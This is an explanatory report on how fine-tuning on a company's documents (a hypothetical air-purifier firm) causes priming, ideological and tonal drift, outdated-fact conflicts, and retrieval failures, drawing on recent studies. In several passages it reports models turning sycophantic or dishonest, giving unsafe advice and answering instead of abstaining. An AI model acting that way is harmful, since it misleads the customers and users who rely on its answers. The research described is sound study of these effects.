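Company documents may often meet the condition for priming, though Sun and colleagues didn't test them. Companies tend to use ordinary words as names for their products, teams and software. Suppose Tarnholt's staff manual contains the sentence "Send all refund requests to Lantern", where Lantern is a piece of software. "Lantern" is a familiar word, but a base model would give it a low probability there. After fine-tuning, the model might also tell customers of other shops to send their refund requests to Lantern.

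The refund period itself is a less obvious candidate for priming. Thirty days is a common return period, so the base model probably already gives "30" a probability well above one in a thousand. If so, interference would better explain the wrong answer about Ostrell, since questions about the two firms' refunds have very similar representations. An unusual period, such as 47 days, would be more likely to cause priming.

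Tarnholt could check this before training by running its documents through the base model, recording the probability of each name and number where it occurs, and marking those below one in a thousand. This requires a model whose token probabilities are available. The threshold comes from small and rather old models, so it may not apply exactly to larger, newer ones.

Newer models show similar side effects. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught false facts to models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. They found new errors in facts up to five links away, where two facts are linked if they share a person, place or thing. They counted every new error, so their results don't show how many of the wrong answers repeated the newly taught fact.

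### Rewriting the text, or undoing the largest changes

If surprise causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this with what they call stepping stones. One of their texts claimed that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first calls the banana bright red-orange and then "vermilion", so the earlier description helps the model predict the keyword. They rewrote the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming. The keywords became much more probable and priming fell, while the models still learned the original texts. Rewording the texts, or adding sentences about their consequences, helped less.

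Tarnholt could rewrite its sentence in the same way: "Send all refund requests through our returns software, an online tool called Lantern."

The second remedy changes the weights after training. The researchers compared the weights before and after 20 training steps and reset the 8% that had changed the most. The model still retained most of what it had learned.

| Model | Median fall in priming with stepping stones | Median fall after resetting the largest 8% of changes |
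|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma-2b | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama-7b | about 50% | about 50% |

The researchers found this remedy by accident. They first tried keeping only the largest 15% of changes, which preserved both memorisation and priming. Keeping only the next largest 15% reduced priming, which gave them the idea of discarding the largest changes. Resetting 4% had only a mild effect. They confirmed that PaLM 2 still predicted Wikipedia text as well as before, but they can't explain why the method works.

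Stepping stones are easier for most companies because they don't require access to the model's weights. For either remedy, the memorisation score measures only whether the model can finish the original text. Customers will phrase their questions differently from that text, so Tarnholt would still have to test whether the model can use the fact in an answer.

### A habit in a released product

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a similar spread in ChatGPT. It traces a sudden increase in mentions of goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which the scoring in reinforcement learning had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions as in responses with them.

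This came from rewards rather than from training on documents. OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop made it worse, because some of the model's own outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, went into later supervised fine-tuning. A company could create the same loop by training its next model on a fine-tuned model's answers.

### Fifty answers about workplace policy

Fine-tuning can spread attitudes as well as words to unrelated questions. Researchers first saw this with harmful training data. After OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice on car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

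In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether material a company might reasonably use could have a similar effect. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers, most of which Claude Opus 4 wrote. The answers in the economics sets leaned left or right but were factually defensible and mentioned no parties or politicians. One set of 50 answers gave advice on workplace policy. For example, the answer to a question about bringing staff back to the office five days a week advised caution because the rule would fall hardest on carers and disabled employees. All the sets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

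The researchers then asked the models 500 questions on topics ranging from criminal justice to technology habits. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for political lean. The shift is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's, so a positive number means a move to the left.

| Training set | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
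| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 |
| Business and finance, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Business and finance, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace policy | 50 | +0.152 |

Fifty answers about office life moved the model about 90% as far to the left as 200 left-leaning answers about economics. The researchers also asked leading questions to bring out extreme views. Training on right-leaning economics answers raised the model's extremity score from 0.09 to 0.28 on the right-wing questions, and training on left-leaning ones raised it from 0.11 to 0.37 on the left-wing questions.

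Several checks support the main result:

- Questions with no obvious political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved after training on economics.
- Judges from three other model providers gave almost the same pattern of scores, and so did multiple-choice questions that needed no judge.
- Scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original, except for a model trained on false claims about food.
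- Putting five of the training examples in the prompt of the original model reproduced most of the shift on economics questions, but much less of it on other subjects.

A company can also use the last check as an inexpensive preview of fine-tuning. If putting a few training examples in the prompt changes the model's answers on some other subject, fine-tuning will probably change them further. Unchanged answers don't rule out an effect, because fine-tuning sometimes changed answers on subjects that the examples in the prompt hadn't affected.

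A neutral training set is hard to write. Graham and colleagues also trained models on balanced economics answers, and these models ended up somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1. The workplace set had no balanced or right-leaning counterpart, so it's hard to tell how much of its effect came from the slant of the answers and how much from the subject or the tone. Its answers also take a clear position, and a plain list of holiday entitlements might have a much smaller effect.

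Part of the effect looks like word association. When asked to choose a direction, such as left or right at a fork in the road, the original model chose the right-hand, clockwise or similar option 47% of the time. Models trained on right-leaning economics did so 54% to 55% of the time, and models trained on left-leaning economics did so 39% to 42% of the time. This is close to priming, except that the effect spread from the political meaning of "right" to its literal one.

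### When only the tone is wrong

For a firm that sells air purifiers, the food-safety experiment may matter more than the political ones. Graham and colleagues had 100 scientifically accurate answers about food safety rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of the pure and the contaminated, while keeping the content accurate. After training on the rewritten answers, the model's score for pushing back on dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on 50 marketing texts for food supplements, in which every claim had some research behind it, lowered the score to 0.59.

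The researchers also measured how credulous the models' answers were by subject, but those results are harder to interpret. The wellness-style model scored 0.48 higher than the original on health, but it also scored 0.27 higher on the control questions, where the score should hardly have changed, so the judge may have been reacting partly to the writing style. The fall in pushback is a more direct reason for Tarnholt to keep its advertising copy out of the training set, especially if customers with asthma will ask the model for advice.

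Graham and colleagues repeated the economics experiment on Gemma-3 12B and found smaller shifts in the same directions, −0.04 and +0.09. Mixing the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant examples reduced both shifts, but unevenly. The right-leaning model then shifted significantly in only two of ten subject areas, while the left-leaning one kept about half its shift and remained significantly different in all ten.

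The researchers don't know how the training affects answers to unrelated questions. They suspect the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and answers other questions as that person would. This would explain why a model trained on the opinions of a snobbish classical music lover moved politically right on some subjects and left on others.

Reading the training data may not reveal the problem in advance. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict which behaviour a dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, so a company might benefit from asking a model to predict the effects of its data. Developers of large models also fail to foresee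 these effects. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

### Traces of the training subject in unrelated text

All these tests depend on asking the right questions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked inside the models instead. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces at one position in a text. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts, mostly unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each model before and after it. At each of the first five positions they computed

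$$\bar\delta_j=\text{average of }\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_j^{\text{original}}\right),$$

where $h_j$ is the middle layer's activation at position $j$. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles its new subject, this average should contain little information about that subject.

When the researchers translated the differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the fine-tuning subject. They also scaled the difference and added it to a model's activations as the model generated text. With this change, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes began to produce something like a baking manual.

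Minder and colleagues studied 33 narrowly trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave GPT-5 the translated words and some of the altered outputs, and let it ask each model five questions. GPT-5 identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without this material, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Many of the models therefore carried a clear trace of their training that ordinary conversation didn't reveal.

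The researchers think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favoring cakes whatever the input. When they removed this constant bias from three of the models, all three did worse on their own training data, and two did better on ordinary text.

Tarnholt's documents are all about Tarnholt, so its model could develop the same kind of bias. The remedy is to mix in unrelated text. For 40,000 training documents, adding 4,000 ordinary ones reduced the traces substantially, and adding 80,000 brought the altered outputs close to normal. But the added text also made Llama 3.2 1B worse at learning the intended facts, and it affected the other two models in the same way to a lesser degree.

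Minder and colleagues warn that results from very narrow training may exaggerate what happens in ordinary fine-tuning. Many safety experiments use narrowly trained models as stand-ins for models with broader fine-tuning. Yet broad training for chat left little or no trace, and more realistic training for a specialist field left weaker traces that were only partly detectable. The warning applies to some extent to Graham's experiments, and also to Sun's, which repeated a single text many times in a row. How far it applies to Tarnholt depends on how varied its training set is.

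### Which layers the training changes

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to keep a newly trained behaviour while stopping its spread to other subjects. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They did the same with sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

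The two rates turned out to be closely related:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

$p_{\text{trained}}$ is the share of responses that show the behaviour on the trained subject, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the share on another subject. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly the behaviour spreads to the other subject as the model learns it.

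When training changed all the layers, different models fell on roughly the same line relating learning to spread for each pair of subjects. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned. LoRA and weight decay also had little effect on the slope.

Training only three neighbouring layers did change the slope. For the spread from medical advice to repairs, it was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. With an invented value of $\alpha=-1$ in both cases, if unsafe medical advice rose from 50% to 84% of responses, unsafe repair advice would rise from 16% to about 36% with the first layers and to about 26% with the last. For unsafe advice, the last layers had the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects.

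Sycophancy, by contrast, spread to other subjects almost completely, whichever layers the researchers trained. A company therefore can't assume that training only the last layers will keep an attitude or tone from spreading to other subjects.

It's also unclear whether this would work for facts. Mukherjee and colleagues taught their models a way of behaving, while Tarnholt wants to teach names, numbers and dates. Kaplan and colleagues found that restricting training to parts of the model protected old facts mainly because the model learned fewer new ones. Tarnholt would have to check whether a model trained only in its last three layers can learn the refund policy, and then ask it about Ostrell.

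## How old and current facts compete inside a model's weights

When Tarnholt's model gives a new customer the old refund period of 60 days, it may have learned both the old policy and the 2025 policy, or it may never have learned the 2025 one. If it learned both, a better question may be enough to get the current answer. Otherwise, it needs more training or a document supplied with the question.

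### One question, several correct answers

A language model's training text spans many years. Some of it places the basketball player LeBron James at the Cavaliers and some at the Lakers, and each statement was correct when it was written. Training usually doesn't use the dates of the texts, so the model has no signal for which statement replaced the other. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole et al., 2021) calls the result averaging, in which the model spreads its probability over several versions, leaving each with little.

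The question "Who does LeBron James play for?" is about the present, but a model's weights don't contain today's date. Without a date in the prompt, the question matches training text from every year.

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured which year a model's answers best match when the question gives no date. The researchers tested Llama 2 70B on questions whose answers had changed at least four times since 2000. The model's training text ran until September 2022, but its answers matched 2019 best. On a word-overlap scale from 0 to 100, they scored 17.2 against the correct answers for 2022 and 55.9 against the best-matching year for each question. The second score is inflated because the average question had about 17 different answers to match, but many of the model's wrong answers had once been right. The researchers suspect that the training text contained too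 little about recent years.

### A newer fact that is present but not preferred

Those scores can't show whether the model lacked the 2022 answer or had it but gave an older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four open base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

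For each change, they compared the model's probabilities for the old and new names after a plain question ("Who is the head coach of ...?") and after one with a date on which the new person held the post ("As of ..., who was ...?"). Names differ in length, so they scored each one by its average log probability per token:

$$s(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(a_i\mid x,a_{<i}),$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the tokens of the name and $x$ is the question. If the new name scored below −3 after the dated question, which is about 5% per token, they treated the new fact as missing. Among the remaining changes, a model was in conflict if it preferred the old name after the plain question and the new name after the dated one.

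The researchers then tried two other prompts on the conflicts. One put a short date before the plain question, and the other told the model to answer with the most up-to-date fact.

| Model | Changes that passed the filter | Of those, in conflict | Conflicts resolved by a date | Conflicts resolved by asking for the current fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
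| Mistral-7B | 65% | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

Including a date in the question worked much better than asking for the current fact, perhaps because text from every year describes its own facts as current. But the researchers had counted these cases as conflicts because one dated question brought out the new name, so it isn't very surprising that a second dated wording also did so 61% to 81% of the time.

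Conflicts also explain only a small part of the outdated answers. Given the plain question, each of the four models preferred the old name for 53% to 54% of the 8,746 changes. Going by the published totals, the dated question reversed that preference in only about 5% of these cases for the smallest model and 14% for Llama.

The date also sometimes made things worse. The same totals imply that it moved the smallest model from the old name to the new one for 2.4% of all changes, and from the new name to the old one for 1.9%. In some of that model's conflicts, the two names may therefore be so nearly tied that any rewording could change the answer. For Llama the figures are 7.3% and 2.8%, which is better evidence that the date itself has an effect.

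Conflicts were most common for changes in heads of state, reaching 23.5% of those changes in Llama. Hossain and colleagues suspect that models give older names instead of current ones because the older names appear more often in the training text, but they didn't test this directly.

### Copying one layer's output into another run

The researchers also looked for the point inside the model where the date takes effect. They used activation patching, which works in three steps:

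1. Run the model on the dated question and save one layer's activation at the question's last token.
2. Run the model on the plain question, but replace the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the preferred name has changed.

Copying the numbers at the most effective layer in each model switched its preference from the old name to the new one in 72% to 85% of conflicts. The weights stayed the same and the plain question contained no date, so the copied numbers were enough to change the answer.

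Patching is less informative about where the facts are stored. It had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of layers, and in Llama it worked best in the last layer. By then the model has nearly finished computing its next token, so the patch copies something close to a completed answer.

In another test, the researchers added the average difference between the dated and plain activations to the plain run. This resolved 29% to 62% of conflicts. A random change of the same size resolved 18% to 31%, which again suggests that many of these preferences were weak.

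These results don't give Tarnholt a ready fix. The models were small and had no instruction tuning, and the main test only compared two supplied names. When the models wrote freely, no method produced the new name in more than 21% of answers, and putting a date in front produced it in 1% to 15%. Many outputs didn't answer the question, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." A chat model would probably do better, but the study didn't test one.

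Conflicts are also hard to detect without already knowing the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on the models' activations and measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random conflict above a random non-conflict. The detector scored 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. A list of one model's conflicts wouldn't help much with another model, because at least one model was in conflict on 1,287 changes, but all four were on only 6.

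Detecting facts that changed after a model's training text ended is a related but easier task. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for this in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, and it scored 0.80 to 0.93 on six instruction-tuned models. If only 20% of answers could be checked, using the detector to choose them would have found 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for a method based on the model's uncertainty about its first token. The detector could help a company decide which answers to look up, but it doesn't cover a model that has already trained on both policies.

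### What an archive of documents adds

Fine-tuning on an archive can create a conflict between old and current facts that the base model didn't have. An old policy tends to survive in several places, such as a staff manual, a help page and an email template, while its replacement may exist in a single file. The date is often only on the cover page, so the training examples may not include it.

Suppose Tarnholt's training set contains three copies of the 60-day policy and one of the 30-day policy, all undated. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, derive the predictor with the lowest loss on data like this. It gives each version its share of the examples:

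$$p(60)=\tfrac34,\qquad p(30)=\tfrac14,\qquad \text{loss}=-\left(\tfrac34\ln\tfrac34+\tfrac14\ln\tfrac14\right)\approx 0.56 .$$

This is Kang's blind guess applied to several versions of one fact. A system that picks the most likely answer would output "60 days" every time.

If every example gives the order date, the model can learn "60" for orders before 2025 and "30" for later ones, and the loss can fall to zero. Zhao and Zhu show that the saving equals the conditional mutual information between version and date,

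$$I(V;Y\mid F)=H(V\mid F)-H(V\mid F,Y)\approx 0.56-0,$$

where $V$ is the version, $Y$ the date, $F$ the fact in question and $H$ the remaining uncertainty. If the versions never changed, the saving would be zero and the model would have no reason to use the date.

Real training usually stops before it reaches the lowest possible loss, which may put the new policy at a further disadvantage. In Gekhman's experiment, models learned unknown facts slowly, and here the new policy appears in training only a third as often as the old one. If the old policy was on Tarnholt's public website, the base model may also have learned it before fine-tuning began.

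Zhao and Zhu measured how long a new value takes to overtake an old one. Their formula for the number of training steps is

$$N\approx\frac{D}{\eta A\lVert g_0\rVert_1},\qquad D=\log P_{\text{old}}-\log P_{\text{new}} .$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, $A$ is a fitted constant, and $\lVert g_0\rVert_1$ is the size of the first gradient, which measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights. If the model initially gives "60 days" a probability of 90% and "30 days" 1%, then $D=\ln 90\approx 4.5$. If the probabilities are 60% and 10%, then $D=\ln 6\approx 1.8$. The first case therefore needs about 2.5 times as many steps at the same speed. In the paper's experiments, replacing a known value took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many steps as teaching the model a value for a person it had never seen.

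### Putting dates in the training text

To help models separate old facts from current ones, Dhingra and colleagues trained T5 models on news articles from 2010 to 2018, with a short label such as "year: 2014" in front of each text. They compared these with models trained on the same articles without labels. On questions about jobs, teams and offices, the labels raised the score only from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100. When asked for the chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the model without labels gave Janet Yellen, while the one with labels gave the correct answer, Jerome Powell. They found that the unlabelled model often produced the more common or newsworthy name regardless of the year.

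Labels also reduced the training needed for later updates. When Dhingra and colleagues added articles from 2019, mixed equally with older ones, the model trained with labels needed 10,000 more steps to match one retrained for 300,000. The model trained without labels learned the 2019 facts but became less accurate on earlier years.

The labels gave the publication date, though, and a 2018 article can describe events from 2012. Tarnholt would have the same problem if someone re-saved the 2022 policy in 2025 and a program labeled it with the file's date. The label should give the period when the policy applies.

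Zhao and colleagues instead used fine-tuning to change which version of a fact a model prefers, without teaching it new facts. They picked 5,000 questions for which Llama 2 70B could sometimes produce the 2022 answer, and trained it on those answers without mentioning the year. Its score for 2022 on other questions rose from 17.2 to 27.9. Putting the year and a few examples in the prompt did almost as well, at 27.4. Training on answers from random years had no such effect, so fine-tuning on an unsorted archive may not make a model prefer current facts. Even the best of these scores is low, so these methods leave most of the problem unsolved.

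*TiMoE* (2025) builds dates into the model by combining separate models for separate periods and switching off those for periods after the date in question. It was about 3% more accurate than ordinary models of similar size.

### Training in date order

Most training programs shuffle their examples, but Zhao and Zhu tested what happens when the records stay in date order. They took a small model (110 million parameters) that had learned the changing jobs and studies of invented people from shuffled records, and trained it further on two kinds of record. One kind covered each person's whole history, with dates and in random order. The other covered changes without dates.

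When the undated records ran from oldest to newest, the model's accuracy on questions that asked for the latest value without giving a date rose from 25% to 93%. It also answered 98% of dated questions correctly. When the researchers shuffled the same records, accuracy on the latest value was 22%.

A second experiment used data more like company documents, with records of 25,000 invented software tools in 25 versions and details such as web addresses that changed between versions. The percentages are for questions that didn't name a version.

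| Training | Latest version correct, recent records shuffled | Latest version correct, recent records in order |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 26% | 98% |
| Further training of an existing model | 76% | 99% |

When the question named the version, every model answered correctly at least 99.9% of the time. The weights held both the old and new details, and the order of training mattered mainly when the question didn't name a version.

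The method also worked on a larger model with real facts. Zhao and Zhu trained Gemma-2-9B on ordinary web text and 5,324 facts, such as who coached Tottenham Hotspur each year. Accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on the latest answers and from 40% to 99% on past years. But date order didn't prevent the model from losing about a quarter of its correct past-year answers on similar facts that weren't in the training set.

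*Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned models in six stages and found a trace in their activations of how recently each model had trained on a piece of data. The trace remained after 30 epochs of training on all the data mixed together. It reflects the order of training, not the dates of the documents. If Tarnholt trained the model on a batch of old manuals next year, the trace would mark the 60-day policy as the more recent one.

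Other recent methods have added new facts through further training, with uneven success. *PASTA* (2026) used paraphrases of news articles to raise accuracy on the articles' contents from 2% to as much as 82%. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that six models learned information from after their original training, but the gains were limited in the Llama family.

Keeping the old version available for questions about the past is a separate problem. The survey *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025) reports that some tests of updating methods treat outdated knowledge as something to remove. Removing it would be wrong for Tarnholt, where a customer who ordered in December 2024 is still entitled to 60 days. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on old and new facts, then on pairs of better and worse answers. When questions specified the period,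 the second stage raised accuracy on old facts from 78.2% to 95.4%, while methods that edit the weights directly reached at most 30.3%. The standard form of training on pairs lowered overall accuracy compared with skipping the second stage, because most pairs differed only in style.

Zhao and Zhu saw similar damage from editing. When they used the editing method ROME to change a person's latest value, about 80% of the model's answers about that person's past also changed. With three other editing methods, 14% to 25% changed.

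### Three old copies and one new one

None of these studies fine-tuned a model on a real company's archive and then asked it about the company's current policies, so any conclusion about Tarnholt is an inference. The software experiment is the closest, but it had 1,000 records for each tool, all in a regular format. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) also deliberately trained a model on contradictions, giving 1,000 of 2,000 invented people a second biography, but these biographies contradicted the first ones rather than updating them.

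| Dates in the training examples? | Date in the question? | Likely answer for a new order | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 days | Good: the lowest-loss prediction, and Dhingra's unlabelled model |
| No | Yes | Probably 60 days | Indirect: no example links a date to a policy |
| Yes | No | Uncertain | Mixed: 22% to 76% correct with shuffled records, 93% to 99% in date order |
| Yes | Yes | 30 days | Good, but mostly from invented data |

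Hossain's results may not carry over to the second row. A date in the question helped the models in that study because their pre-training text contained plenty of clues about who held office when, while Tarnholt's four undated examples contain none.

The last row also depends on how Tarnholt writes the dates. Zhao and Zhu labelled each record with its own year or version, and asked about years and versions that appeared in training. But for a customer who orders in March 2026, the model has to work out that a policy dated January 2025 still applies. Examples with a range of order dates would make this easier, such as "I ordered in March 2026" with "30 days" and "I ordered in December 2024" with "60 days". Tarnholt's website could then add the order date to each question so customers wouldn't have to.

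More copies of the new policy would help with undated questions. With four more, "30 days" would appear in five of the eight examples and become the most likely answer, although the best prediction would still give "60 days" a 37.5% probability. Deleting all three old copies would remove the competing answer, unless the base model had already learned the old policy. But the model would then probably tell the customer from December 2024 that the deadline was 30 days, when it was 60.

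## What retrieval improves over fine-tuning, and why models still invent answers

With retrieval, Tarnholt would not have to decide how many copies of each policy to put in a training set. It would keep the 2025 policy in a folder, and when a customer asked about refunds, the model's prompt would include "30 days" from that policy.

Fine-tuning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta\theta$, while retrieval adds passages $C$ to the question $q$ and leaves the weights alone:

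$$p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y\mid q)\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_\theta(y\mid q,C).$$

The weight change $\Delta\theta$ from fine-tuning affects every later question, while the retrieved text $C$ affects only the question it accompanies. Adding a policy to the folder therefore can't make the model forget the EU's 14-day period. Staff can also open the passage behind an answer and replace the file if the passage is wrong. But the model still tends to answer when it lacks the information.

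### Direct comparisons of the two methods

*Investigating the Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning* (Lakatos, Pollner and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval with fine-tuning on specialist texts about corn growing, urban monitoring and medicine, using models that are now old, such as GPT-J and Llama 2. Retrieval scored 13% to 17% higher than fine-tuning on two measures of shared wording and 36% higher on a measure of similar meaning. Fine-tuning scored slightly higher on a third measure of wording. Similar wording is weak evidence of accuracy, since a wrong answer may differ from the right one only in saying "60 days" instead of "30 days". The retrieval system also used a version of Llama 2 already trained to follow instructions, which may explain part of its lead.

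*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured correct answers instead. It tested three 7-billion-parameter models on more than 10,000 new multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which the models had not seen in pre-training. Each question required the model to combine several facts. There were four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

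| Model | Unaided | Trained on the raw text | Retrieval | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Retrieval was far better than training on the raw text, which is the easiest kind of training for a company to set up. Training on questions and answers did better still, but the comparison favours it. Different models wrote the training and test questions, but from the same passages, so training covered much of the tested material. The trained models had also been trained on this kind of question, while the models using retrieval had only three examples in the prompt. On general science questions, the same training raised accuracy from 34–46% to around 80% or more, so part of the gain probably comes from learning how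 to answer such questions.

Retrieval doesn't always help. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on medicine did significantly better on US medical licensing questions than a general model given textbook passages. Retrieval did not significantly help either model. However, a base model has already learned a good deal about medicine, but nothing about Tarnholt's refund policy.

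For facts like Tarnholt's, the evidence favours retrieval over training on the unmodified documents. Training on a large set of questions and answers might produce a more accurate model, but Tarnholt would have to revise the set and retrain whenever a policy changed. The comparisons tested only the new material or the specialist field, so they don't measure how much training damaged the model's recall of unrelated facts.

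### Failures at every stage

A retrieval system can fail because the search misses the right passage, the passages it finds are incomplete, or the model misreads a complete one. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) counted failures on 51 questions about a single document. With embedding search, the evidence never reached the model in 13 cases, the model declined to answer 11 answerable questions, and it gave 14 answers that the evidence did not support. With keyword search, the corresponding counts were 7, 7 and 8. The sample is small, but better search alone would not have prevented every failure.

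### Why company archives are hard to search

Sun and colleagues built *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, a collection of documents for a fictional technology firm, and measured how similar its documents are to one another. They computed an embedding for each document and compared the cosine similarities with those among real documents from Onyx, the software company where most of the researchers work, and among public web pages.

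| Average similarity between | Fictional firm | Onyx | Public web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document and its ten nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Two documents on the same broad topic | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Two documents on different broad topics | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Many company documents cover the same products, projects and customers, so many of them lie close to any given question. When two documents' embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $s$, their similarities to any question can differ by at most $\sqrt{2-2s}$. For near-duplicates with $s=0.99$, this limit is about 0.14, and the actual difference is usually much smaller. A search can therefore easily rank Tarnholt's 2022 policy first.

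Codenames also make embedding search harder, because an embedding model trained on public text associates "Lantern" with lamps rather than with Tarnholt's returns software. Sun and colleagues suggest this as one reason embedding search did worst of the three systems they tested on 500 questions. The third system let a model explore the folders with file-search commands for up to ten minutes per question. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers in all three systems.

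| | Keyword search | Embedding search | File exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Required documents found | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Correct answers, questions worded unlike the document | 44.8% | 32.8% | 42.4% |
| Correct answers, questions with no answer in the archive | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Embedding search found only about a quarter of the required documents for those questions, although it is meant to help when a question and a document use different words. When the archive grew from 5,000 documents to the full half million, neighbouring documents became more similar, and both keyword and embedding search found a smaller share of the required ones. Tarnholt has few policies, so they would be easier to search unless it also indexed years of emails and support tickets about refunds.

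The perfect score in the last row is based on only 20 questions. A system that fails on 14% of such questions would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

### Related passages without the answer

A search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) gives a test for whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer it. They are sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in them, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a company can run it while customers are asking questions.

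| Question to Tarnholt | Passages found | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to return a purifier? | 2025 policy | Yes |
| How long do I have to return a purifier? | 2022 policy only | Yes, although the answer is outdated |
| How long do I have to return a purifier? | Both policies, without dates | No, they contradict each other |
| How long is the warranty on the Tarnholt Mini? | Warranties for other purifiers | No |

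Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the test correctly to 93% of 115 difficult examples. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from three public datasets. In one dataset, whose questions require combining up to four facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient passages.

The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the passages were insufficient. They still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly by drawing on knowledge they already had. Other correct answers came from guessing on yes-or-no questions or filling a small gap in the passages. The model has no such knowledge of the Mini's warranty, so a company can expect fewer correct answers about its own products when the passages are insufficient.

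Adding passages also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is intended, since the passages made many of the questions answerable. Testing whether retrieval also makes models abstain less when they should abstain requires questions with no available answer.

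*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) built such a test from the public Minecraft wiki. It gave 27 models a March 2025 copy of the wiki and asked them 700 questions that the copy could answer and 300 about features that the wiki first documented after that date. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The search returned related pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, which didn't answer it.

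| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: model admits it lacks the answer | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: model denies that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

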